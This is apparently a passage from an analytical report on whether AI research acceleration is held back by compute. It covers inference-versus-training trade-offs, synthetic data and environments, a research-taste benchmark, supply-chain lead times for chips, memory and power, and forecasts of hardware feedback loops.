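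Other new methods depend on scale. *Model Carving* (2026) describes a technique for which the gain in "looped" Transformers, which reuse the same layers several times, rises from 1.33 at 140 million parameters to 1.71 at 1.3 billion. In standard Transformers the gain is only about 1.07. Testing only the smallest size would have understated the benefit for looped models, but testing a few sizes was enough to show it growing.

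Choosing training data is harder to study at small scale. Lourie and colleagues' method does not cover it, because models trained on different data can have the same loss but different abilities. Wang, Wu and colleagues found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) that a slight change in the learning rate could reverse which of two datasets looked better. They fixed much of this by training the small models with a very low learning rate. Rankings of 23 datasets from a 125-million-parameter model then closely matched those from a carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter model (a correlation above 0.95). This is encouraging, but a billion parameters is still tiny by frontier standards. Forethought cites another study in which filtering out poor data helped at low compute but hurt at high compute.

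Small runs cannot prove that their results will hold at larger scales. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that researchers have to check this with larger experiments. Labor and small runs can therefore reduce the number of large runs a company needs, perhaps by ruling out 99 ideas in 100, but they cannot replace the last few large runs.

Most of this evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes, and nobody has published a comparable measure of how those gains change with scale. Forethought thinks these gains probably depend strongly on scale, because a model too weak to solve any of the problems has no successes to learn from. If so, small models would be a poor guide to some of the most valuable methods.

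## Whether progress can move to inference compute and synthetic data

According to Forethought, new techniques such as reinforcement learning sustained the pace of AI progress in 2025, despite a shortage of good web text that should have slowed it. Developers often respond to shortages by changing how they build capable models.

Being able to switch recipes raises σ, just as a choice of research methods does. The relevant elasticity therefore covers all available recipes, and an estimate based on one recipe may be too low. But a new recipe helps only if it uses less of the scarce input. Having a model practice on automatically checked problems saves text but uses more chips, so it doesn't help a company that is short of chips.

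### Buying capability with inference compute

A company can get more from a model it has already trained by letting it reason longer, giving it several attempts, or running many copies on parts of a problem.

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that applying this formula to an average success rate exaggerates the gain, because some problems are harder than others. The table shows this for two models that both solve 5% of problems on the first try.

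| Attempts | 5% chance on every problem | 10% chance on half the problems, none on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The company also needs a way to recognize the correct attempt. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson collected estimates of how far companies could trade training compute for inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces these estimates. In each row, one kind of compute can fall by up to the factor shown if the other rises by the factor beside it.

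| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Train a smaller model on more text | 16 | 5 |
| Search through possible moves in a game | 40 | 40 |
| Remove parameters that matter little | About 10 | About 10 |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 10 | 28 |

Their rule of thumb was that each technique can cut one kind of compute by about a factor of 10 but requires somewhat more than a factor of 10 increase in the other.

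Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found a similar rate for newer models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens (pieces of text) to reach the score that models with ten times the training compute reached with 111,300. He estimates that a tenfold cut in training compute requires a 25-fold increase in inference compute, although these two token counts differ only 14-fold. Smaller models also use less compute per token, which would make the required increase smaller still. Both ratios are rough because the models differed in age and training data.

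If offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute always took 25 times as much inference compute, capability would depend on T^1.4 × I, where T is training compute and I is inference compute. This is a Cobb–Douglas function, so σ between the two would be 1. By Epoch AI's formula, the most efficient mix would put 58% of the compute into training. But this tradeoff holds only over a limited range. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores eventually stop rising with more inference compute, and from that point σ is close to zero.

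The range over which extra inference compute is useful has grown with newer models. *More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured time horizons on cybersecurity tasks at an 80% success rate. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. In an earlier analysis, AISI found that each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so hard tasks can become very expensive.

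The gains depend on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Larger compute budgets helped a great deal in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, but much less on health care questions. Running separate attempts in parallel helped least on tasks where an agent has to build on its own earlier steps, such as software work. AISI concludes that extra compute helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code.

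Sometimes a larger training run is the better choice. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared ordinary models with models trained to reason at length, whose answers were 7 to 15 times as long. On general multiple-choice questions, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters needed a fifth of the training compute of a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model to reach similar accuracy.

### Why the same chips still set a limit

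More inference gets around a limit on the size of training runs, but it uses the same chips and power. If cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires 25 times as much inference compute, it saves compute overall only if inference originally used less than about 4% as much compute as training. That suits a company that wants excellent answers to a few hard research questions, but not one with a billion users.

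Companies can also get more inference from each chip. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity per unit of compute therefore rose about 1.8-fold.

Planning for heavy inference can make text the scarce input. A training run takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. Making k attempts takes about 2Nk operations per token. With both compute budgets fixed, a company that halves N can make twice as many attempts, but it needs twice as much text to use its training budget. Roberts and colleagues fitted this trade-off to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters and found that the best models were far smaller than Chinchilla scaling recommends and trained on far more text.

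Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the need for inference compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's benchmark results that matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute typically takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. He expects most further gains from this kind of training to require longer reasoning, which raises the cost of every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that this estimate rests on limited data and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

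### Training material that models make

Models can rewrite existing web pages in other styles to produce pretraining data. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes this as a supplement to web text, because collecting more of the web had brought rapidly diminishing returns. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters and found that the share of rewritten text that works well settles at about 30% of the training data. At that share, a fixed stock of human text supports a training set only 1.4 times the size of that stock.

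Reinforcement learning needs environments, each with a task, the files or software to work on, and an automatic check of the result. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) describes how a model can write all of this:

1. The model writes the instructions, files, tests and a reference solution together.
2. A program runs the reference solution against the tests.
3. The environment goes into the training set only if the solution passes.

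This catches tasks that are broken or impossible, but it doesn't prove that the tests would reject every wrong solution.

More environments do improve performance. *CUA-Gym* (2026) cites two software engineering projects in which performance was still rising at tens of thousands of generated tasks. It rose with the logarithm of the number of tasks, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of tasks by the same factor. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), the difficulty is now keeping environments correct and varied. One project it covers made over 45,000 environments from more than 10,000 software repositories, so much of their variety came from existing software.

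Software suits this method because a computer can run the tests. It is harder to write automatic checks that work across many desktop applications, and harder still to check whether an essay is insightful or a research direction is promising. Companies can use a model as the judge in such cases, but this takes compute and the model can be wrong.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the phone maker Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, which raised the model's score on a coding benchmark from 58.4 to 72.6. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts at tasks. Updating the model accounted for 43.5% of the cost. Over half went to running models, with 43.8% spent on generating the attempts and 12.7% on grading them.

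### Whether a shortage of data would stop an acceleration

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) thinks better data accounts for a large part of the progress that extra compute does not explain, which forecasters often credit entirely to better algorithms. Qwen3, a Chinese model, has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which he attributes mainly to its training data. AI companies also pay experts large sums to write problems, worked answers and environments. Millidge says he relies more on experience than on detailed evidence, and he proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data to settle the question.

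*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment of this kind with public designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a gain of about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. If the two gains were independent, they would have multiplied to 44-fold, so they overlap considerably.

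The result supports Millidge's view for small models. It may not hold for large ones, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text and benefit more from scale-dependent designs. The benchmark consisted mostly of easy multiple-choice questions, and the experiment left out synthetic data. Most of the newer datasets were better selections from the same web pages, and the progress available from better selection is finite.

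Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that better data and scale-dependent algorithms each explain only part of the measured gains. It finds Millidge's case strongest for synthetic data and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But distillation requires a capable model to learn from, so it helps companies catch up more than it helps the leader advance.

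In a 2026 analysis, Forethought accepts that much of the measured progress in AI may come from data. It still expects that if AI began to accelerate its own development, data shortages would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

| Shortage | Why it could arise | Forethought's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Past progress used ever more data | Better software needs less data for the same capability, and experiments can reuse data |
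| Quality | Above human level, there are no better experts to copy | AI can think longer to write better examples, and many problems are easier to check than to solve |
| Coverage | Techniques that AI invents have no textbooks or old code to learn from | AI can write many examples, at a cost Forethought calls a "paradigm tax" |

Forethought argues that the quality and coverage problems make each stage of progress harder by about the same amount. Suppose three successive stages would otherwise take 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If each takes 50% longer, they last 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and progress still accelerates. But if the delay compounds, so that the stages take 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 times as long, they last 18, about 20 and about 23 months, and progress slows down.

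A constant handicap leaves the returns to research unchanged. However, the estimates of those returns come from years when companies were also drawing on a stock of human text and expertise. If data accounted for two thirds of the growth in algorithmic efficiency, as in the small-scale experiment, and that source ran out completely, returns of 1 would fall to about a third, far too low for an acceleration. Forethought agrees that forecasts are too aggressive if data quality becomes much harder to improve, but it expects a one-time slowdown as AI passes human level. It adds that data in many areas are already close to the best experts can provide. If progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

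A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter argues that by the time AI can do all AI research, companies may have spent tens of billions of dollars on training environments for every kind of office work. Many of the easy gains would then be gone before automated researchers started. But Greenblatt has noted that many past improvements in data came from simply testing different datasets, which automated researchers could also do.

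### Data that only work can produce

AI companies can collect data on what goes wrong when their own systems do AI research. Data on surgery or machine repair accumulate only as people or machines do the work. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which every task produces data that make machines better at it, and machines take over a task when they can do it more cheaply than people.

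In the basic model, data from one task do not help with others. Machines eventually take over every task if σ between tasks is no higher than 1/η, where η (eta) measures how strongly more data raise machines' productivity. With η at 0.5, for example, σ must be 2 or less. Complementarity therefore helps automation in this model, although it holds progress back in the bottleneck argument. The economy has to keep doing complementary tasks even when machines do them badly, and those tasks keep producing data. If tasks replace each other easily, production moves to the ones with plentiful data, and machines may never learn the rest.

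Full automation is slow, however. With a fixed stock of capital, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. If that share were proportional to 1/t and stood at 10% in year 10, it would reach 5% in year 20 and 2.5% in year 40. Each halving would take twice as long as the one before, whereas in Aghion and colleagues' model every halving takes the same time. If the economy can also invest in more capital, growth becomes explosive despite the slow spread of data. The model treats data as essential but leaves out AI systems that learn to need less of it. Forethought expects AI researchers to invent such systems and thinks companies could then collect enough data for most jobs in a few months.

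### Better judgment about which experiments to run

Another way to cope with fixed compute is to choose experiments better. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AI systems do this on eight research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models. The AI system under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments. Each run had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and 120 hours of total time.

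Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is 2 for a system that needs 20 GPU-hours to match what the expert achieved in 40.

The best of 20 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores, regardless of compute used, doubled every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Recent models have therefore improved more in how soon they reach good results than in how good their final results are.

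With σ at 0.7 and equal weights, a multiplier of 2.3 would raise the speed ceiling from 5.0 to 11.5 if it applied to a whole company's research. Several features of the test make that too optimistic:

- The tasks need only one chip and have quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks this could be chance.
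- The multiplier measures time saved on one chip. Getting the same result with half as many chips working in parallel is a different achievement.
- None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined contained a wholly new idea. The human submissions did not either, so the test says little about inventions on the scale of the Transformer.

More thinking seems to reduce the need for experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, its multiplier rose 1.38-fold, although the 95% range (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain. In a 40-hour run, a gain of that size saves about 11 GPU-hours, worth $28 at their prices. The extra thinking cost more than $100 and also used chips.

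Training models to have better judgment about which experiments to run is also expensive, because checking a choice means running the experiment. If each practice attempt took 40 GPU-hours, a training step with as many attempts as Xiaomi's would take a million GPU-hours and cost $2.5 million, almost as much as Xiaomi's entire reinforcement learning run.

### Where the shortage goes

| Change | Saves | Needs more of |
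|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning and repeated attempts | Training compute | Inference compute |
| Smaller models with longer training | Inference compute | Text |
| Rewritten text | New human text | Inference compute |
| Generated environments | Experts' time | Inference compute and reliable checks |
| Better choice of experiments | Experiment compute | Inference compute |

The first four changes can loosen a limit on training runs, text or expert labor, but if chips are the scarce input, they mostly shift demand for chips from one use to another. Choosing experiments better can reduce total demand for chips if the thinking uses less compute than the experiments it replaces. In TasteVal's small experiments, extra thinking cost more than it saved. For an experiment with a thousand times as much compute, the same 1.38-fold gain would save about $28,000 of GPU time, and even ten times as much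 thinking would cost little by comparison. Good judgment is therefore worth most for near-frontier experiments, but nobody has yet measured it there.

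## How quickly chip factories, lithography tools and power plants can be added

A company that has run out of ways to save compute has to wait for more chips, which need factories to make them and power to run them. Calculations of the speed ceiling hold this supply fixed, which is reasonable for any period in which a surge of AI labor could not change how much compute arrives. Supply can still grow during such a period, because chips, buildings and turbines that companies ordered two years ago will arrive next year whatever AI systems do.

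### From the data center to the lithography machine

Suppose a company decides in December 2026 to add one gigawatt (GW) of AI data centers, which would draw about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), an April report from the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts the cost at $40–50 billion, including the computing equipment. That is five to ten times the cost of a nuclear plant of the same power. The building itself takes two to three years, according to *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026), a news article about the IEA's November 2026 outlook.

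Each AI processor needs fast, high-bandwidth memory beside it, and a process called advanced packaging joins the two in one housing. Packaging capacity limited the supply of AI chips in 2025, but by early 2026 high-bandwidth memory was the tightest limit. The leading processor systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027, and each gigabyte takes up three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. The IEA reports that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Current production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027, so the company's one gigawatt would use 4% of a year's output.

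The IEA estimates that a new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation. TSMC, which makes most of the world's leading AI processors, came close to that in Taiwan. It broke ground on a factory for 5-nanometer chips in Tainan in January 2018 and began mass production there in the second quarter of 2020. Its first factory in Arizona took much longer. TSMC announced it in May 2020, started building in 2021 and began mass production in late 2024. In 2023 the company blamed delays on a shortage of workers who knew how to install chipmaking equipment. Much of the extra time therefore came from a lack of local experience.

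The factory also needs lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. ASML sold 42 of them in 2021, 40 in 2022, 53 in 2023 and 44 in 2024. A chipmaker that finishes its building early cannot increase its output of advanced chips until the machines arrive.

Chip factories also need some materials that have no substitute, such as the helium that cools their equipment. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants. Chipmakers have since relied on stocks and other suppliers.

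### From the grid connection to the power plant

On the power side, the company needs a grid connection, transformers to change the voltage, and a power plant with spare output. The table gives recent lead times for both sides. The memory figure comes from *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article about the April report.

| Stage | Lead time or yearly output | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data center building | 2–3 years | O'Sullivan, November 2026 |
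| High-end memory | 1–2 years | *The IEA Weighs in*, 2026 |
| Chip factory | About 2 years; in Arizona, 4.5 years from the announcement | IEA, April 2026; TSMC |
| EUV lithography machines | 40–53 a year between 2021 and 2024 | ASML |
| Transformers | 2–3 years on average, up to 5 for the largest | IEA, April 2026; O'Sullivan, November 2026 |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years | IEA, April 2026 |
| High-voltage line or substation | About 4–6 years | O'Sullivan, November 2026 |
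| Grid connection | 5–10 years in many places | IEA, April 2026 |
| Large grid expansion plans | 10–15 years | O'Sullivan, November 2026 |

Electrical transformers used to arrive within 6–12 months of being ordered. Gas turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA summary *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

The IEA projected in its November outlook that data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 if governments keep to their stated policies, Euronews reported in *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That is roughly twice the 2025 figure and about 3% of the world's electricity demand. The IEA expects 120 GW of new data center capacity by the end of the decade, more than three quarters of it for AI servers. O'Sullivan adds that 93 large AI sites already under construction will need about 50 GW,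 which would take two years of memory output at the limit of 25 GW a year.

These projections have hardly changed even though spending has risen sharply. The largest cloud and data center companies announced $715 billion of investment for 2026, 75% more than in 2025. Yet the April report projected data center demand of 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, close to the IEA's projection from a year earlier. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides from June with the same title as the report, attributes the stable projection to bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains. If money could quickly buy more capacity, a 75% increase in investment should have raised the 2030 projection much more.

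### Queues and construction

A quoted lead time usually includes time spent waiting in line as well as time spent on the work itself. If a manufacturer has orders for 250 turbines and ships 50 a year, a new customer waits five years, even though each turbine takes less time than that to build. Raising output to 75 a year would cut the wait to just over three years.

Manufacturers need another production line to increase output, but they hesitate to pay for one. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that they plan to expand existing factories modestly but build few new ones. Some of the delay therefore comes from their doubts about future demand, and firm long-term orders could shorten it without new technology.

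Lead time determines when new capacity arrives, while the number of EUV machines, turbines and skilled installers limits how much can arrive at once. If chipmakers start ten factories together, all ten can be ready in two years if there are enough builders, machines and materials. To supply more chips in 2029, AI labor would have to help shorten lead times and increase the supply of these machines and workers.

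### What AI labor could speed up

| Stage | Work that AI labor could shorten | Work that it could not soon shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | Design, site selection, permit applications | Pouring and curing concrete, wiring, installing cooling |
| Chip factory | Layout, scheduling, finding the causes of defects | Building clean rooms, installing and calibrating machines |
| Lithography machine | Improving the design, planning production | Making precision mirrors and other parts, assembly |
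| Grid connection | Engineering studies, planning around peak demand | Legal notice periods, building lines and substations |
| Turbines and transformers | Design, managing suppliers | Casting, winding, testing, transport |

Baumol's argument applies to construction schedules. A project might take 36 months, with 30 months of physical work and 6 of design and paperwork. If AI made the design and paperwork ten times faster, they would take 0.6 months and the whole project 30.6, a saving of 5.4 months, or 15%. Infinitely fast AI would save only 18 more days.

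Saving time on every project would raise the stock of compute once but leave its later growth rate unchanged. If all new capacity arrived 5.4 months sooner, the stock at any date would be as large as it would otherwise have been 5.4 months later. With the stock growing 3.3-fold a year, that is a gain of about 70%. The gain would start to appear only when the first accelerated projects were finished, two and a half years later.

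Even this saving disappears if another stage takes longer. Suppose the 36-month project is a data center, and its grid connection takes six years. Finishing the building 5.4 months sooner would only leave it without power for longer. To bring the data center online earlier, AI labor would have to speed up the grid connection instead.

The law sets minimum times for some steps. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance. The meeting on Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, although everyone involved wanted to move quickly. AI could prepare the documents for such a meeting in an hour, but the notice period would still be 15 days. Governments can change these rules,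 but opponents of a project may want to keep them. In the second quarter of 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed 20 US data center projects worth $98 billion.

AI labor may help more by getting extra output from existing factories. A new production line usually makes many faulty chips at first. If engineers raise the share of working chips from 60% to 80%, the output of working chips rises by a third with no new building or machine. This gain is limited, since eliminating every fault would raise output by only two thirds from the 60% starting point.

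### How the stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year

Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's figure that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it grows 36-fold in three years, which is only slightly longer than it takes to build one chip factory. ASML's sales of EUV lithography machines barely rose between 2021 and 2024. Growth this fast cannot have come mainly from new factories and power plants.

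Part of the 3.3-fold growth came from better chips, because the estimate measures computing power and a new chip counts for several old ones. Electricity use by AI data centers grew by 50% in 2025, so computing power per unit of electricity would have had to grow roughly 2.2-fold to account for the rest. The IEA also tracks the largest AI sites by satellite, and their capacity more than tripled in 18 months, or about 2.1-fold a year. By that measure, better chips and better use of them increased computing power roughly 1.6-fold.

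The rest came from AI's rising share of capacity that already existed or that companies were building anyway. According to Kauf's slides, electricity use will triple at AI data centers by 2030 and rise by 40% at conventional ones. Combined with the IEA's totals, these figures imply that AI sites used about 170 of the 485 terawatt-hours that data centers used in 2025, or 35%. They also imply that AI accounted for about four fifths of that year's increase, while conventional data centers grew by only about 5%.

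The same shift happened in chip factories. TSMC told investors in January 2025 that revenue from AI processors had more than tripled in 2024, to roughly 15% of its total revenue. It could do this without tripling the size of its factories because phones, personal computers and other products still used most of its capacity, and their share could shrink.

How much room is left varies by input:

- **Processors.** If AI processors started at 15% of TSMC's output in 2024 and doubled every year with no new factories, they would take up everything in less than three years. AI's share of physical output was probably below 15%, because AI processors sell for high prices, so there may be somewhat more room. But TSMC's other customers would not give up all their chips.
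- **Memory.** Almost no slack is left. Stocks are down to weeks, and more memory for AI now means less for phones and computers until new factories open. The IEA expects the shortage to last at least until late 2027.
- **Electricity.** Data centers used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, so AI could grow several times over before total generation became the limit. The difficulty is getting power to particular places. In several large markets, O'Sullivan reports, announced data centers would need more than the local system's entire peak demand.

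The IEA's projections suggest that AI compute would grow more slowly as this room runs out. They show AI's electricity use tripling between 2025 and 2030, which is growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. If computing power per unit of electricity keeps growing 1.6- to 2.2-fold a year, AI compute would then grow about 2.0- to 2.7-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. Epoch AI found 2.6-fold growth for the year to November 2026, which is within this range, but one year is too short to establish a slowdown.

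### What slower compute growth would do to AI capability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates how such a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reason in three steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective training compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.
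2. Algorithms improve through experiments. Because ideas get harder to find, algorithmic efficiency can keep growing steadily only if experiment compute keeps growing.
3. If experiment compute and training compute grow at the same rate, a slowdown in compute reduces both sources of progress by the same proportion.

Growth in the time horizon is therefore proportional to growth in compute, with both measured in doublings per year. If compute doubles half as often, so does the time horizon. Halving the number of doublings per year reduces 3.3-fold annual growth to about 1.8-fold.

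The rule requires each tenfold increase in effective compute to multiply the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in training compute but use nearly the same algorithms. A single slope fitted both families fairly well over a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute. Ten times the compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long, though the largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted. The researchers call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

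The forecast is based on OpenAI's spending plans to 2030, as *The Information* reported them in September 2025. In these plans, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
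| One-week tasks at 50% reliability, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

A slowdown delays later milestones more because more of the growth they require happens after it begins. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, a milestone that was then one year away takes two years, a delay of one year, and a milestone that was five years away takes ten, a delay of five.

The calendar dates are probably too late, because they extend a trend in which the time horizon doubled every seven months. Tadepalli estimates that it has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The proportional rule could still hold with the faster trend.

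A bigger limitation is that the main model leaves out research labor. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a self-sustaining acceleration from software alone. Their forecast therefore shows what follows if the skeptics are right about compute, but it isn't evidence that they are.

An appendix adds human researchers and sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiment compute, to 1. If compute growth halves and the number of researchers keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, growth in the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The number of researchers grows too slowly to make up for the missing compute.

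AI labor could grow much faster, which would change the answer. The next table applies the appendix's formula to a fall in compute growth from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. It uses two sets of weights because the appendix gives two thirds of the weight to labor, while Ho and Whitfill's study, the source of the figure, gives two thirds to compute.

| Growth in research labor after the slowdown | Change in time horizon growth, two thirds of the weight on compute | Change, two thirds of the weight on labor |
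|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold a year, as before | 46% slower | 42% slower |
| 10-fold a year | 19% slower | 20% faster |

With tenfold growth in labor, progress slows down or speeds up depending on the choice of weights. If σ is below 1, the result would move back toward the proportional rule as labor kept growing.

### The case for shorter lead times

AI companies have good reason to pay extra to build faster. A gigawatt of AI data centers costs $40–50 billion, and most of that buys equipment that loses value while it sits idle without electricity. A company would pay twice the usual price for a transformer or turbine if that let its data center start a year earlier.

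A company that pays more moves up the queue, but the others then wait longer. Higher prices increase total supply only once new factories are built. Memory prices, for example, rose about tenfold in little over a year, which gave manufacturers a very strong incentive to expand, but the shortage will still last until at least late 2027 because new factories take two years to build.

On-site power plants avoid the wait for a grid connection. Kauf counts 47 GW of planned on-site gas projects for US data centers, and the IEA found from satellite images that construction had started on about a fifth of them. The IEA expects 15–27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States. That would be a useful contribution, but a minority of the 120 GW of new data center capacity in the November outlook.

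A data center that generates its own power without the grid as backup needs 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses, so a 1 GW site needs 1.3–1.7 GW of generators. Many of those generators are gas turbines, which have their own five-year queue. The IEA therefore doubts that on-site power is faster at large scale. Small nuclear reactors will take longer still. Google, for example, has ordered 500 MW from the reactor developer Kairos for delivery by 2035.

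Better use of the existing grid looks more promising. More than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting for connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Better grid technology and more flexible rules could connect up to 1,600 GW of them in the near term. For example, a rule could let a data center connect early if it agrees to use less power when the grid is under strain. The waiting projects include solar farms, wind farms and batteries as well as data centers, so only part of the added capacity would power AI directly. AI labor could help work out which projects can share a line, since this is mostly calculation and planning, but grid operators and regulators would still have to accept the results.

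### AI that improves and builds chips

In a Forethought paper on three kinds of intelligence explosion, Davidson and colleagues make a stronger version of the case. They describe feedback loops in which AI speeds up its own hardware supply. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more AI to design still better ones. In the chip production loop, robots build factories and chips, which run the AI that designs better robots.

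Each loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. The table gives the authors' estimates, which they call very rough.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new models (about 3 months) | 50% | 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and making the new chips (many months) | 65% | 6 factors of ten |
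| Chip production | Building factories (years) | 80% | 5 factors of ten, and 9 more with solar power from space |

Feedback loops with longer delays are more likely to accelerate. For chip technology, the estimate is based on history, in which each doubling of all hardware research inputs has been followed by about five doublings of computing power per dollar. For chip production, Davidson and colleagues argue that doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, and any improvement in robot design makes output more than double. They estimate about a 75% chance that the software and chip technology loops together accelerate, and about a 90% chance when chip production is included.

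Improvements in chip technology matter most for the next few years because they need no new factories. Existing factories can start making a new design within weeks. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that making as many chips as already existed would take about 12 months. If the new chips also do more work per watt, the same transformers, turbines and grid connections support more computing. A design that doubled efficiency would increase computing as much as doubling the power supply of every site that used it.

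AI labor may yield less than the historical record suggests, because the five doublings came from all hardware research inputs together, including laboratories, test factories and experimental machines, and AI would increase only the thinking. Davidson and colleagues accept that counting only thinking would lower the figure. They also expect chip research to be harder to automate than software research, because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside a few companies and the experiments are physical. Today's kind of chip also allows only about two of the six factors of ten.

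Robots would loosen the later limits, but a chip factory has a long supply chain. Robots that could assemble a factory would still need EUV machines, which need mirrors, which need specialized machines to make them. Davidson and colleagues reply that AI will automate the quick steps first and use that progress to shorten the slow ones. They argue that much faster production is possible, citing the fact that a population of fruit flies, each with a working brain, can double in days. They concede that chips may take longer to make because, unlike a fly's brain, they can run arbitrary software.

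Their estimates leave out regulation and conflict, and they concern whether progress would eventually accelerate, not how soon. One scenario they find plausible is close to what skeptics expect in the short run. AI software rapidly improves by a factor of about 1,000 and then slows down. Hardware progress takes over, but long delays keep it slow at first, so the bottleneck lasts for years before hardware progress becomes extremely fast.

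### How long supply can be treated as fixed

How quickly compute can be added depends partly on whether one company or the whole industry is adding it. A single company can get more research compute within months by moving chips from serving customers to research, renting more, or outbidding others. Cunningham and colleagues note that one company can buy more chips with its growing revenue without raising their price much. When all AI companies buy more at once, prices rise, as they have for memory.

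For the world as a whole, the lead times suggest the following.

| Time after a surge in AI labor | Supply that the surge could change |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | Which companies and uses get the chips; how efficiently they run |
| 1–3 years | Chip designs, the share of working chips, memory and packaging lines, power use at existing sites |
| 3–7 years | New chip factories in quantity, lithography machines, transformers, turbines, many grid connections |
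| Over 7 years | Major transmission lines, new kinds of reactor, possibly factories that robots build |

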